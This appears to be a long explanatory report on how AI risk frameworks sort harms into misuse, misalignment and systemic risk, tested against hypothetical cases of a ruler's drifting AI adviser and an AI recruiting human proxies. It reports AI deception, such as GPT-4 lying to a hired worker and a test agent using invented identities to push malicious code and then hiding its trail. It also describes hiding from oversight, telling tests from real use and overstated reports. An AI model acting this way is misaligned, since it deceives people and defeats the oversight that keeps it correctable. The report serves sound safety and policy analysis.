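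The third subdomain covers AI that acts against human goals, especially those of its designers or users. Its longer description explicitly includes goal drift and AI that manipulates or coerces people into harmful acts, such as giving it access to weapons, so the proxy scenario fits best here. I would also choose this subdomain over the other two for the ruler who had no plan to stay, because only it covers what went wrong before he changed his mind.

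Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but their coders still had to choose the single most relevant one. The team mostly puts autonomous weapons under "malicious actors", even though these weapons can malfunction and cause unintended harm, because it sees the risk as coming from the people who decide to control and use them. By that reasoning, if a ruler approves the advice of an AI that has drifted, the ruler's approval might matter more to the classification than the AI's drift.

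The choice is harder because the domains "malicious actors" and "AI pursuing its own goals" are both partly defined by cause, even though Slattery and colleagues wanted separate taxonomies for causes and consequences. In the ruler scenario, choosing a subject therefore comes close to choosing a culprit. A coder who had carefully answered "other" for entity would still single out the ruler or the adviser with the subject label.

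### Finding gaps and counting harms

The repository is most useful for finding what a framework has left out. The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% of documents mention risks from interactions between AI systems, which are relevant to the proxy scenario if the AI recruits other AIs. *TASRA* has no entry in any of the three subdomains that could fit the ruler scenario, despite its story about mediation software that governments cannot do without. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has entries under power centralization and AI pursuing its own goals, but none under loss of human agency, though it discusses people handing tasks to AI out of convenience. These gaps may come from the repository's coding as much as from the frameworks, so they are best treated as possible omissions to check.

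Other researchers have used the repository for similar comparisons. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their AI models, and compared them with risks in the repository. The developers concentrated on technical issues such as bias and safety. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked with the MIT team to map over 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents to a set of taxonomies that includes AI risks (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

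The repository's team left out documents that cover only one kind of risk, sector or place, and everything not in English. A study devoted to AI advisers and coups would therefore not qualify, even if it analysed the ruler scenario better than any of the 74 frameworks.

The shares measure how often frameworks list a kind of risk and how finely they divide it, not how often harm happens or how likely it is. Nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, while another nine added that December contributed about 200. Splitting fraud into ten kinds produces ten entries instead of one, however common fraud is. Slattery and colleagues say that the database does not capture likelihood or severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a separate expert survey on severity and a separate incident tracker for reported harms. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported incidents, also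 carries labels that Simon Mylius generated automatically, based on the repository's taxonomies.

The authors are less careful when they suggest how regulators could use the shares. They propose training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for those caused by AI systems. This may work when a clerk misreads a chatbot's answer or a model leaks personal data. In the ruler scenario, a technical standard might have caught the drift while the ruler was still honest, but once he wants to stay in power, he can exempt his adviser from it.

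## Schemes used by governments, regulators and AI companies

Governments and AI companies mostly use much shorter lists of risks than the MIT repository's. These lists have more practical effect, because a risk's place on one can decide which tests a company runs before releasing a model and how it must respond to the results.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into three classes. In malicious use, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In malfunctions, AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The report surveys the science for policymakers, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

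The three classes are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and a risk may belong to more than one. Google DeepMind's research paper contains almost the same caveat. Still, the report has to put each subject in a chapter, and three subjects that bear on the ruler scenario are in three different classes.

Bengio and colleagues place manipulation under malicious use. They describe it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness, and they focus on people who use AI for fraud or propaganda. They acknowledge that AI can also manipulate people when nobody planned it. For example, a companion app tuned by its developer to keep users engaged may reinforce harmful beliefs.

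The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, but only in its "active" form, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. In the "passive" form, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they lose control without any system taking it. The report partly covers this form in its chapter on human autonomy, which it classes as a systemic risk. That chapter also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI's output without enough scrutiny.

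The report does not discuss a drifting adviser, but under its definitions the best fit is malfunctions in general. The closest subject within that class may be reliability, which includes misleading advice and chatbots that invent facts. A ruler who got the idea of staying in power from his briefings has been manipulated, but this isn't malicious use, because nobody used the AI to harm him. He relies on AI too much, but systemic risks come from widespread use, and he is one man. This is also not yet an active loss of control, because he could still dismiss the adviser.

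The ambitious ruler scenario belongs under malicious use, although the four topics in that chapter don't include seizing power. The proxy scenario fits more easily under loss of control, at least once people can no longer stop the AI. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities that could make loss of control possible.

Their discussion of tampering suggests another version of the ruler scenario, in which someone interferes with the model's development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice. If an engineer had planted the adviser's slant, the case would be malicious use, even though the briefings might look exactly as they do when the adviser's aims drift. An investigator would need the model's training history to tell the two cases apart.

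### Primary responsibility in a textbook

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter for an AI safety textbook, uses a similar three-way split. It sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: people (misuse), AI systems (misalignment), or the interaction of complex systems (systemic risks).

Grey and Segerie treat competition and accidents as "risk amplifiers", which can make a risk in any class more likely or more severe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had counted these as two of their four sources of catastrophe. Under Grey and Segerie's scheme, a case can instead be classed as misuse, with competition as an amplifier.

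Their treatment of power is less helpful for the ruler scenario because it puts the ruler and the harm he causes in different classes. He intends to concentrate power, so he fits their misuse class. That class explicitly includes nation states, so it covers him even if his own agency built the adviser. But they list the concentration of power under systemic risks, which they describe as threats that no single actor intended.

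The drifting adviser would count as misalignment if the ruler had no plan to stay in power. If he had one, Grey and Segerie's definitions fit less well, because they say misalignment occurs "despite good human intentions". Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes and present their classes as an aid to explanation. In one of their examples, misuse leads to misalignment when someone corrupts a model's training. In the ruler scenario, a misaligned adviser can instead lead the ruler to misuse his office.

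### The European Code's four named risks

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on the most serious risks. The experts who led drafting of that part assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

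The EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report both use the term "systemic risk", but the Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm. A terrorist attack planned with a model's help can therefore be a systemic risk under the Act and malicious use in the report.

As CSET explains in a summary of the Code, developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
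- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The list doesn't classify harms by who or what is at fault. Misalignment is in a separate list of possible sources of risk, along with weak human oversight and inappropriate use. A company can therefore record a harm under one heading and its causes under others, without deciding which cause mattered most.

#### Whether the wording covers the ruler

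The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of a model "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The Code's glossary doesn't define the latter term, but it surely covers a head of government. The definition gives particular weight to long interactions and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so it fits years of slanted briefings well.

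It is less clear whether the definition requires a human manipulator. "Enabling" suggests that the model helps somebody else, and "strategic" suggests a plan. An adviser that slants its briefings to advance its own aims has a strategy, but the word hardly fits one that has only picked up a tendency to dwell on unrest. However, the Code tells companies to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, and to resolve doubts about the risk list by considering how likely and severe the harm is. A company that ignored the case because no human was behind it would therefore have a weak argument.

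The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. The ruler can shut his adviser down and its developers modify it regularly, but they cannot reliably direct a system whose aims have drifted without their noticing. The case of the ruler who had no plan to stay therefore plausibly falls under both definitions. These are inferences from the wording, since the Code gives no such example.

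The case of the ambitious ruler counts as harmful manipulation if he uses the adviser to frighten his ministers or the public. If he only has it draft orders, neither definition fits. The Code lists concentration of power and harm to democratic processes only among the examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks.

In the proxy scenario, the AI's aims fall under loss of control. Deceiving a courier would usually not count as harmful manipulation, because that category concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

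#### What a company must do

For each of the four named risks, a company that signs the Code must write scenarios, test the model and set measurable risk levels based on what the model can do. It may also base the levels on the model's tendencies. It can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, then assess it again.

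The Code gives a company more discretion over concentration of power. The company must consider this risk, but it may conclude that its model doesn't pose it. If it finds that the model does pose the risk, it can use other criteria where measurable levels are unsuitable. The Code therefore applies most loosely to the case of an ambitious ruler who wants only drafting help.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident to the EU's AI Office depends on the kind of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might include a cancelled election in a member state. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, so it might never begin if nobody notices the model's role.

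The report can describe mixed outcomes better than a single label can. The company must describe the chain of events that led to the harm, directly or indirectly, and later add an analysis of the root causes. That account could start with the update that changed the adviser, then cover the briefings and the ruler's decision. But the Code applies only to companies that sign it, and the Act's obligations apply only to models on the EU market. A ruler outside the EU whose own agency built the adviser would not have to report anything.

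### Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

AI companies have also written rules for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve sets of these rules, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One common element is the capability threshold, a level at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. A company can test for an ability before anyone has misused it, and without deciding who would be to blame.

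Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April and is the fourth version since May 2024. It has one group of thresholds for misuse and another for misalignment and the automation of AI research. Two of these thresholds are the most relevant to the scenarios.

| | Harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Misuse | AI research and misalignment |
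| Ability | Changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Understanding its own setting and getting round basic oversight |
| Level of harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Possible safeguards | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, checks on users | Alignment training, monitoring, audits, limits on what the model can do |
| Uses that need an approved risk assessment | Release outside Google | Release outside Google and high-risk use inside it |
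| Evidence of safety | Risk assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | Periodic risk assessments |

In the April revision, Google DeepMind added a lower kind of threshold, called "tracked", which is the kind used for stealth. Manipulation has only a higher "critical" threshold, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory because research on manipulation is new.

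The framework defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the manipulation category, which the company introduced that year, described models that "could be misused" to change beliefs. An earlier research paper from the company had classed an AI that manipulated city planners as misalignment. The classifications differ because the 2025 category assumes that a person wants to manipulate others, while in the paper's example the AI does.

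A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected. The threshold does not mention a human manipulator, so if the adviser's model is that persuasive, it reaches the threshold whether the ruler is its victim or its user. It also reaches the stealth threshold if it can hide its slant from basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

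The framework has no threshold for seizing power. An ambitious ruler who wants help with persuasion counts as a threat actor using a listed ability, but the list doesn't cover one who wants only competent drafting. In the proxy scenario, the AI is more likely to meet the threshold for stealth than the one for manipulation, because hiring a courier for an errand takes hardly any manipulation.

### What the placement changes

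Suppose Google's staff are deciding how to handle the model behind the adviser. If they treated the case as manipulation, they would measure how far the model can change people's minds. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants. If they treated it as misalignment, they would check whether the model slants its advice without being asked to, and whether it hides this. A model that scores low on a persuasion test could still slant its advice.

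Bengio and colleagues list two experiments that come fairly close to an adviser's work. In one, 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI. Within five minutes their beliefs had shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. In the other, 108 people took part in realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents, and half an hour with an AI trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Neither experiment compared the AI with a human, so a dishonest aide might have done just as well. Even so, they suggest that a persuasion test should include drafting and summarising as well as debate.

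The safeguards also differ. Account moderation and checks on users are meant to catch an adversary. The ruler who had no plan to stay would pass them because he is a legitimate customer whom the adviser is misleading. Audits and alignment training address the adviser. Google could apply both sets of safeguards, and both include monitoring, but the misuse group does not require the company to look for a model with its own aims.

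Placement can also affect whether a duty exists. The AI in the proxy scenario might, for example, work on security systems inside Google and persuade a contractor to plug in a device. If its model had reached only the manipulation threshold, the framework would not require approved safeguards for this use, because the misuse rules cover releases outside the company. If the model had reached the stealth threshold, Google would have to assess this high-risk internal use and add safeguards if the remaining risk was unacceptable.

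#### Below both thresholds

Suppose instead that the ruler's AI adviser is only moderately persuasive and could not evade even basic oversight. It reaches neither threshold, and under the framework a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk. But the ruler trusts the adviser and has stopped reading anything else, so moderate persuasiveness is enough to sway the ruler, and the adviser doesn't need to evade oversight because nobody audits its briefings.

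Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: a capable system, a tendency to use its abilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Google DeepMind's thresholds mainly measure capability. The company considers a model's tendencies and the scope of its release in the assessment that follows once a model reaches a threshold.

In the proxy scenario, testing a model alone can similarly underestimate what it could do with human helpers. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, one of the steps towards copying themselves. But an AI that can hire people could pay someone to pass the check.

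Drift in the adviser's aims makes a gap more likely. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a new version only if the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the earlier case for its safety. An update that changed the adviser's aims but not its abilities would not meet that condition. The periodic assessments would still catch it if the model had already reached the stealth threshold. The European Code is stricter on this point because it lists a material change in a model's tendencies as a reason for a company to review its safety framework.

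### The case for separate lists

Separate thresholds let a company's staff measure an ability before release, compare the result with a level they set in advance and know which safeguards to consider next. A requirement to prevent "harmful combinations of human and AI decisions" would be much harder to test or enforce. Separate thresholds also make each team less likely to assume that another is responsible.

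A scheme that lists risks separately can still cover combinations. Google DeepMind chooses its critical thresholds by examining the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the abilities a model would need. It could add a path in which a model acting as a trusted adviser needs only modest powers of persuasion. The company reviews its framework at least once a year and says it continues to look for further areas of risk.

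The objection is that thresholds work best when the danger lies in one strong ability. Many people could do harm with a model that can design a pathogen, but the danger of a moderately persuasive model depends mostly on who relies on it. A manipulation threshold low enough to cover the ruler's AI adviser might also cover most useful chatbots. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that safeguards limiting manipulation would probably also curtail educational and commercial uses.

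A list of thresholds also makes the tests look more dependable than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability or tendency could go unnoticed until after release. This most affects tests for a misaligned adviser, because such a system may have a reason to behave well while its developers are watching.

The European Code partly addresses the worry about gaps. A company must judge both the overall risk from its model and each listed risk to be acceptable, and it must consider whether one risk could trigger another. The company could write a scenario in which an AI adviser whose aims are drifting works for a leader who consults nobody else. But the Code doesn't require the company to choose that scenario, or require the leader's office to have anyone else read the adviser's briefings.

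## Recorded cases of AI acting through people and of officials relying on AI

Nobody has recorded the ruler scenario or the proxy scenario in full, but parts of the proxy scenario have happened, mostly in tests. Some officials consult chatbots, and one government has given an AI system a ministerial title. No leader is known to have relied on an AI adviser whose aims had drifted.

### AI systems that sought people's help

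The best-known early case comes from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's 2023 document on the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on an online marketplace for help with a small task it could not do itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model denied it, gave a false excuse and got the help.

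OpenAI listed this under risky emergent behaviour, separately from harm that users might intend. The worker was deceived into helping, like the courier in the proxy scenario, but researchers had set the model's task. The system card also reported that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves without help. The case shows that a model could deceive a stranger in a short exchange, but it is little evidence of whether the model would pursue a plan of its own.

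A case from July 2026 went further, because nobody had planned for the AI to contact anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, most of them in one sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

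In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

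A maintainer is harder to replace than a courier because only a few people can approve a change to the project. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AI systems also helped one another in this case. The agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

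#### An assigned aim and unsanctioned means

AISI called the incident "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and contrasted it with people deliberately misusing public models. That puts it closer to misalignment than to misuse. Unlike the AI in the proxy scenario, though, the agents were pursuing an aim AISI had given them, which was to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive people, and AISI says the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

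The testers also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. Someone using Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's four sources of risk could therefore argue that this was an organizational risk. But the faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

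AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected real people, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test, it would be too strong to say that it deliberately deceived a real person. Its behavior might still count as misalignment under Google DeepMind's broad notion of what an AI "knows", because a readiness to deceive people when a task is hard comes from the system and its training.

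### People setting the aim and AI doing the work

In an espionage campaign that came to light in September 2025, people instead acted through an AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

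Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

Anthropic treated the case as misuse. That label is natural if cases are classified by intent, because the operators wanted the break-ins before Claude did anything. Under a scheme based on who carried out the attack, the case would mostly be attributed to the AI. According to Anthropic, Claude also lacked the wider malicious context, so its position was a little like that of Krook's innocent agent, a worker who runs an errand without knowing it is part of a crime.

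Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The operators had to check its results before relying on them. Like the ruler, they approved steps based on what an AI had told them, and a few minutes is not long to review several hours of work. But Anthropic attributed the false reports to hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, and nothing in its account suggests that Claude was steering the operators towards an aim of its own. The operators could also test a stolen password by trying it, a simple check that the ruler lacks.

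### How persuasive AI is in conversation

A few incidents cannot show how often people would go along with an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied the related question of how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, which concerned opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

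The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

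The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

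The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

#### What the results imply about recruiting helpers

The donation result shows that AI can get strangers to give up a small amount of money, not just change their opinions. But this is quite different from recruiting a helper. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, the money came from a bonus they had just received, and the cause was respectable. Giving 20 pence to a charity also carries no legal risk and arouses no suspicion.

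For recruitment, whether someone agrees at all matters more than how generous they are, and AI's advantage was smaller on that measure. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers, and those who gave also gave more with AI. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers. That might not matter for a single errand, but it would for an accomplice who has to stay loyal for months.

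The AI was also following instructions to persuade, so the experiments measured its ability to recruit people, not its tendency to do so. An AI with money may have little need to persuade anyone, since it could pay people to run errands through a marketplace like the one Mehta and Deshkumar studied.

The findings on opinion may be more relevant to the ruler, whose adviser can fill a briefing with more claims than he could check. A single conversation would probably not have much lasting effect. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But the ruler reads his adviser's work every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a minister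 the ruler has trusted for twenty years might do better against an AI than the debaters did.

### Albania's AI minister and other official uses

Albania's AI system Diella has the title of minister but does not yet do its main job. When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders. A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported that its role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development.

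Rama said at a 2026 press conference that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the government was ready to start building, according to a transcript from the Albanian Government Council of Ministers. Diella is supposed to collect companies' documents from public registries, help draft the terms of tenders and evaluate bids. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside it. *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he also said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

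None of this shows drift. Diella is not known to have awarded any contracts, so there are no decisions that could reveal a change in its aims. Romania's AI adviser Ion is an even clearer reason not to take such announcements at face value. It was introduced in 2023 to summarise what citizens wanted, but Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the prime minister's live conversation with it was staged. By early 2025 Ion's website had stopped responding.

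Steering is a more serious concern in Albania, though there people would be steering the AI, the reverse of the ruler scenario. Kayser-Bril fears that officials could favour certain bidders by tampering with Diella's code or training data, leaving no trace in a system that nobody can audit. They would then present the result as impartial. Rama's promise of manual checks partly addresses this, if outsiders get enough information to use them.

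Prosecutors investigating the agency behind Diella accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the alleged scheme did not involve the contract to develop Diella, and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the system itself for wrongdoing.

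Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He said every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). This is a sensible rule for tenders, but it would not exclude the drifting adviser, because the adviser's orders already carry the ruler's name.

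Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson consulted ChatGPT about his work. This case involves less technology but is in one way closer to the ruler scenario, because he was a head of government. His 2025 remarks don't establish that an answer ever changed a decision, and there seems to be no public account of how his use developed afterwards. Nothing suggests that the chatbot steered him, but a leader's own description is weak evidence of this, since the ruler in the scenario would also say that he only asks for advice and makes up his own mind.

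### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the aim | Who acted | Who knew | What the reporter called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the online worker | Researchers | The model asked, the worker helped | The researchers, but not the worker | OpenAI: risky emergent behaviour |
| Pressure on a software maintainer | AISI set the task, the agent chose the means | The agent, while the maintainer refused | Testers learned later, the agent's understanding is unclear | AISI: unsanctioned agent behaviour |
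| Espionage campaign | Human operators | Claude did most of the work, operators approved key steps | The operators, while Claude lacked the wider context | Anthropic: misuse |
| Charity donations | Researchers | AI persuaded, participants gave | Participants knew the cause, but not whether they faced an AI | Hackenburg and colleagues: persuasion |
| Diella | Albania's government | Officials, as the new tender system is unfinished | The public knows the plan, but few details | The government: a minister |
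| Swedish prime minister | The prime minister | The prime minister | He knew he was consulting a chatbot | He called it a second opinion |

Several cells are open to dispute. In the maintainer case, the agent arguably set its own aim when it decided to get malicious code approved, even though that served AISI's task. AISI itself is uncertain what the agent knew. The reported division of labour in the espionage campaign comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own product, and "most of the work" is weak evidence of who was in control.

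There is an open dispute about who answers for Diella's actions. Kayser-Bril reports that a September 2025 decree gives Rama responsibility for its "establishment and functioning", while ABC Color says the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for its decisions. Both can be true, since running a system is different from answering for a particular contract. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to Albania's Constitutional Court. Diella's title is also contested, and a digital expert in Tirana told the news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

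## Proposals to replace the split between misuse and misalignment

People and AI systems shared the work in most recorded cases, which is partly why the labels for those cases can be disputed. Several writers on AI risk think such sharing is normal and the labels are flawed.

### The quarrel over "accident"

In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger asked people to stop dividing catastrophic AI risks into accidents and misuse, at least without caveats. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable. He expected developers to release dangerous systems recklessly, because most people will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which hardly anyone does. Krueger thought most existential risk from AI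 was structural, like climate change.

Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on its four risk areas, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused companies, because it implies that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, even though developers' incentives push them to be less careful.

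Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, asked whether the whole dispute was about connotations. He asked if Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a phrase for an event that the people who started the AI had not specifically wanted. Krueger said he would, because the phrase still assumes that there is one AI which somebody starts, and this rules out many of the ways things could go wrong.

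Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction of this kind because newcomers misunderstand his warnings that AI could kill everyone. They assume he means that somebody will use AI to do so, even after he has corrected them many times. He needs a way to say that the AI would be doing something its makers never wanted. But he agreed that some outcomes are neither accidents nor misuse. For example, two countries could fight a war with AI on both sides and the crossfire could wipe out humanity, even though each AI may have been doing what its generals asked.

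The law grades culpability more finely. Krueger's post included a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out such a scale. A person may intend a harm, know it will follow as a side effect, know it might follow, fail to see a danger they should have seen, or have had no way of knowing.

This scale covers the indifferent helper in the proxy scenario, who knows that harm might follow. It also distinguishes a company that never tested the ruler's adviser from one that found the slant and sold the adviser anyway. But it grades each person separately, so a case involving several people gets several grades. It can't grade the AI unless someone determines what the AI knew.

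Rob Bensinger, also commenting on Krueger's post, raised a different objection when someone proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". He argued that engineers who don't feel reckless will conclude that the warning is about somebody else, and that arguing about developers' states of mind draws attention away from the properties of the AI.

### A rule for would-be dictators

Bensinger thought the concepts behind the disputed words were natural enough: an AI does something very bad, and its developers either intended that or did not. Most of the published frameworks have no rule for cases that involve a good deal of both intent and accident, but Bensinger offered one. If someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align his AI, Bensinger would count the result as an accident. He reasoned that it doesn't matter what a person wanted to do with an AI if he is "completely unable to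 achieve that goal", since events will unfold much as they would in any other accident.

The rule works well in extreme cases. If the adviser used the ruler's coup to take control of the ministries and the ruler was powerless within a week, the ruler's ambition would explain very little about the regime that followed.

The ruler scenario is less extreme. The ruler stays in office, as he wanted, but the adviser's drifted aims affect whom he appoints and how far his orders go. His wishes still shape part of the result, so he is not "completely unable" to get what he wanted. The rule sets no threshold for how much he must lose before the case counts as an accident.

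An investigator could label each part of the outcome separately. The postponement would be misuse, because the ruler wanted it. The arrest of a general whom he had always trusted would be an accident, because he ordered it only after months of slanted briefings. Separate labels are more informative than one, but the parts affect one another, since that general may have been the only person able to force an election. The label could also change over time. In the first year the ruler gets what he wanted, but by the tenth he may be signing orders he doesn't understand, with no event marking the end of misuse.

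A further difficulty is that Bensinger asks about the developers' intent. If a company built the adviser and wanted none of this, the case is an accident and needs no tie-break. The rule applies only if the ruler counts as a developer, as he might if his own agency built the system.

Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or just knowing that it would probably follow. The answer would determine how to classify a case in which a ruler guesses that his AI adviser exaggerates and keeps using it because the exaggeration suits him.

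*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* drew a later comment from its own writer, who doubted that this kind of sorting was worth the trouble. When something goes wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives. The outcome could be called "misuse" if the cause is mostly intent, "accident" if it is mostly incompetence and "structural" if it is mostly incentives. But nobody has said what "mostly" means, and the writer no longer saw much need to decide.

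That is sound advice for anyone looking for causes, but it doesn't help a company that has to assign a case to a team. The list of three also contains only human failings, so the adviser's drift would have to be classified as incompetence by whoever built it, even if they had done everything anyone then knew how to do.

### Bob and his business software

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, classifies disasters by who wanted them, then argues that the question of who wanted a disaster may have no answer. She first defines a disaster as misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it and it happened through error.

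Grace gives the example of Bob, who is considering an AI system that plans business strategy. His business would thrive with the system and struggle without it. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace writes that he probably doesn't hesitate to use it, just as businesses don't hesitate to run petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe.

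The only goal of the systems in her story is for certain businesses to succeed on paper. The systems make money for their owners and accumulate resources and influence over the centuries. Eventually they put everything in the universe into many flourishing twenty-first-century companies, which leaves the future worthless.

This future satisfies the AI systems' own strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it came about only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. Legislators or the technology's makers may also have left that choice to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes come from many choices driven by different values, so it may not make sense to trace one back to a single party. The technology gave Bob and the AI an option that was better for them and worse for everyone else, and "they chose it together". She thinks this is a natural way for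 an economy to destroy the future.

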